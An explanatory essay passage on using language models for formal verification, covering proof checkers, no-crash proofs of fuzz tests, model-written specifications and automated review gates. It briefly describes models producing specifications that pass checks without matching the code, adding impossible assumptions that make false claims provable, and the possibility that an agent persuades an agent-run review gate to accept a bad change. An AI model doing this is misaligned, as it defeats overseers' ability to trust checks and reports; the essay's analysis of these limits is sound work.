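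1. For an empty list, the function returns an empty list, so both parts hold.
2. Assume that the function correctly sorts every list of *n* prices. Given *n* + 1 prices, it sets one aside and correctly sorts the other *n*.
3. It then inserts the remaining price. Everything before that price is smaller and everything after it is at least as large, so the output is in order. The insertion also restores the one copy that was missing, so the counts match.
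4. The function therefore works for *n* + 1 prices. Since it works for none, it works for one, then for two, and so on for every length.

A *proof checker* accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly, so nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning. If the sorting function always returned an empty list, the model would have to prove that an empty list contains two 3s, which is impossible using only valid steps.

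But the checker would accept a proof that the empty-list function meets the first specification in the table, so a person still has to notice that the specification is too weak. Two short lines of specification take less time to read than the code, but the reader has to imagine wrong functions that would satisfy them, much as a benchmark auditor has to imagine bad patches that would pass the tests. Even the last specification may not be enough for the shop. It does not limit how long sorting takes, and if the shop sorts whole products by price, it does not specify which of two products with the same price comes first.

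### What Claude proved

The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. All 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs always exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers place in the code). The guarantee holds under these conditions:

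- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread, with all the library code it needs built into one file.
- The program runs on a RISC-V processor, and the processor and the Linux operating system behave as the project's model of them assumes.
- The program has a fixed amount of memory.

Fuzz testing could not establish this, because it cannot try every possible input. There are about 18 billion billion possible inputs of just eight bytes, and a computer testing a million per second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

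Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, as Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, which let a program write outside its allotted memory. If Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version. Users benefit only after the maintainers accept the fix and the users install it.

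The property Claude proved resembles the weakest sorting specification. An image library that turned every photograph into a blank picture could satisfy it. The guarantee also doesn't cover library functions that the fuzz tests never call.

This complicates the comparison with seL4, a *microkernel* (the core of an operating system) and a landmark of formal verification. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's project took a few weeks. Even if all 15 people named on Anthropic's post had worked full time for a month, the total would be 1.25 person-years. But seL4's proof establishes more. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, it shows that the microkernel does exactly what its specification requires for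 every input. A smaller part of Anthropic's project is closer to this standard. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published definition of its format.

### What people still have to read

People still have to read what the 180 million lines depend on, though not the lines themselves. This includes the statement of the no-crash property, the models of the processor and Linux, and the fuzz tests, which determine what the proofs cover. If the model of Linux is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to a real computer. Anthropic is publishing parts of this trusted material and has invited others to verify it. It is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove.

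The material that people must trust can be long. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. Those 26,000 lines are 0.4% of the length of the proof but three times the length of all of seL4's C code.

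A proof about compiled machine code leaves less to be taken on trust than a proof about source code, because it does not depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason for verifying machine code. The drawback is that each proof applies to only one compiled version of a program. Anthropic and Theorem verified RISC-V programs, but many computers use x86 processors, which run different machine code. Leip describes a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux, which the team believes is the first published proof of its kind.

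Reading the trusted part carefully is also harder than it sounds. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics in one of its papers. A mistake in the trusted part had made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but the team found most of the problems only after building a tool to make the material easier for people to audit.

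### How well models write specifications

The same rule turned every fuzz test into a specification, so nobody had to write a separate one for each of the 123 libraries. Theorem's *lf-lean* recommends this approach more generally. People define once how to generate specifications for a whole class of tasks, so their work does not grow with the number of tasks. When an agent translates programs into another language, for example, the specification is always that the new program must behave like the old one.

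The shop's loyalty scheme has no such general rule. Somebody has to turn a plain-language description into a specification, and models are still unreliable at this. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) had the model gpt5.3-codex write specifications for programming-contest problems. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 (36%) conflicted with the problem on at least one test case. When the same model then judged its specifications, it approved 49 of these 191 and rejected 26 of the other 336. If a team kept only the 359 approved specifications, about 14% of them would be wrong.

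A successful proof is only weak evidence that the specification is good. *VerusEval* (2026) compared model-written specifications with reference versions and, among those with a valid proof, could prove fewer than half equivalent to the reference. The others are not necessarily wrong, since two specifications can be equivalent even if nobody has proved it. Specifications with valid proofs scored 0.958 on a measure of how well they rule out wrong outputs, while those with failed proofs scored 0.810.

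Showing a model the code can make its specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models both a requirement and a faulty program. The models wrote a specification that was valid and consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Some specifications were wrong in a way that would let the faulty program pass, and more than half of these had copied the program's mistake (82% for GPT-5.5). It therefore seems safer to have the specification written before the code, or by a model that hasn't seen the code.

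Models may also reproduce a description they remember instead of describing the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude essentially repeated the description from the research paper that introduced the method. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

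In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model added the condition that *x* is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, any program would satisfy a sorting specification that applied only to lists with fewer than zero items.

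Testing a formal description against the real program catches some of these errors. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into the proof language Lean. Python has no precise written definition, so CPython's code had to serve as the reference. Before trying to prove anything, they ran each copy on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results with real Python's. A second agent reviewed the work. The project has led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

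### Reviewing decisions in place of changes

If people can check a short specification and leave the rest to a machine, they might do the same with ordinary code review. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people review the decisions and contracts that changes must respect, instead of reviewing each change. A decision records a choice and the reasons for it. A contract fixes what two parts of a system may expect from each other, such as whether a time is in seconds or milliseconds. Automated *gates* compare every change with these records, and only people can approve changes to the records themselves.

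The argument rests on a simple model of what happens when agents produce more changes than people can read. Some changes rely on outdated facts about the project, and the number of these that escape review each day is

escapes = *r* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ) × (1 − *ρd*)

*r* is the number of changes per day, *k* is the number of recorded facts each change relies on, and *s* is the chance that any given fact is out of date. Reviewers read a share *ρ* of the changes and catch a share *d* of the problems in those they read.

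Suppose the shop's reviewers can read 50 changes a day. The other values in the table are illustrative figures from Gholinejad: each change relies on five facts, 5% of facts are out of date, reviewers catch 80% of problems, and a gate catches 90%.

| Situation | Changes per day | Escapes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every change | 50 | about 2 |
| Reviewers read one change in ten | 500 | about 104 |
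| The same, but only 1% of facts are out of date | 500 | about 23 |
| A gate checks every change | 500 | about 11 |

In the model, ten times as many changes lead to 46 times as many escapes if people keep reading at the same rate. Not every escape is a fault, because a fact whose source has changed may still be true. The model gives good reason to think that reading alone can't keep up, but the benefit of gates depends on the assumed 90%. Gholinejad has built OSTEON, a set of tools for this way of working, but reports no measured effect. OSTEON's review gate is a procedure that an agent follows, and that agent can make mistakes that a proof checker would not. A more capable agent might also persuade it to accept a bad change.

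Keeping the records up to date also takes work. When a source changes, somebody has to check whether the facts based on it still hold, and Gholinejad acknowledges that this work may grow with the number of changes. Of 452 popular projects on GitHub, 220 had instruction files for coding agents. In the typical file that named other files or folders, between 9.5% and 22% of those names matched nothing in the project, depending on the counting method. Some of the unmatched names may refer to files the project generates later, so this is only weak evidence of neglect. It is more telling that OSTEON's own repositories contain no decision records.

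### Requirements that nobody wrote down

One of Gholinejad's invented scenarios closely resembles the online shop's cache. A project decides not to store copies of a price and records why. Months later, an agent assigned to speed up the pages adds such a copy. The gate finds the old decision and alerts a person, who can withdraw the change or replace the decision.

The gate could not have found the decision if nobody had recorded it. The same is true of the shop's requirement that all price changes go through one function. A maintainer who reads the code might notice the three scattered lines and realise that the project needs such a rule. If people stop reading changes, they lose this way of discovering requirements.

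Writing a specification is another way to discover them, because it forces people to answer questions that the code leaves open. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove that the queue works, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what happens if memory runs out. Models can also look for behaviour that seems to break an unwritten rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that bugs of this kind rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of using models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. But only the people responsible for the program can decide whether the behaviour a model finds is a mistake.

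A team could also keep reading a random sample of changes to look for missing requirements. Suppose one change in 100 breaks a requirement that nobody has written down, and reviewers who read such a change notice the problem 80% of the time. If they read 50 of the 500 daily changes, they have a 33% chance of discovering the requirement on a given day, and an 87% chance within five days. They can then add it to the records so that the gate checks every later change. Sampling works for mistakes that recur, but not for a single change that loses every customer's data.

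Good architecture is harder to protect this way, because its value depends on future changes and nobody can specify "easy to change" exactly. But a team can still turn parts of a design into precise rules that a program can enforce. For example, a rule that only the pricing module may change a price or delete its stored copy would have blocked the agent's three scattered lines. People would first have to choose the design, and later notice if the rule no longer suited the shop, perhaps because outside sellers now set their own prices. Until they noticed, the gate would keep rejecting even good changes that broke the rule.
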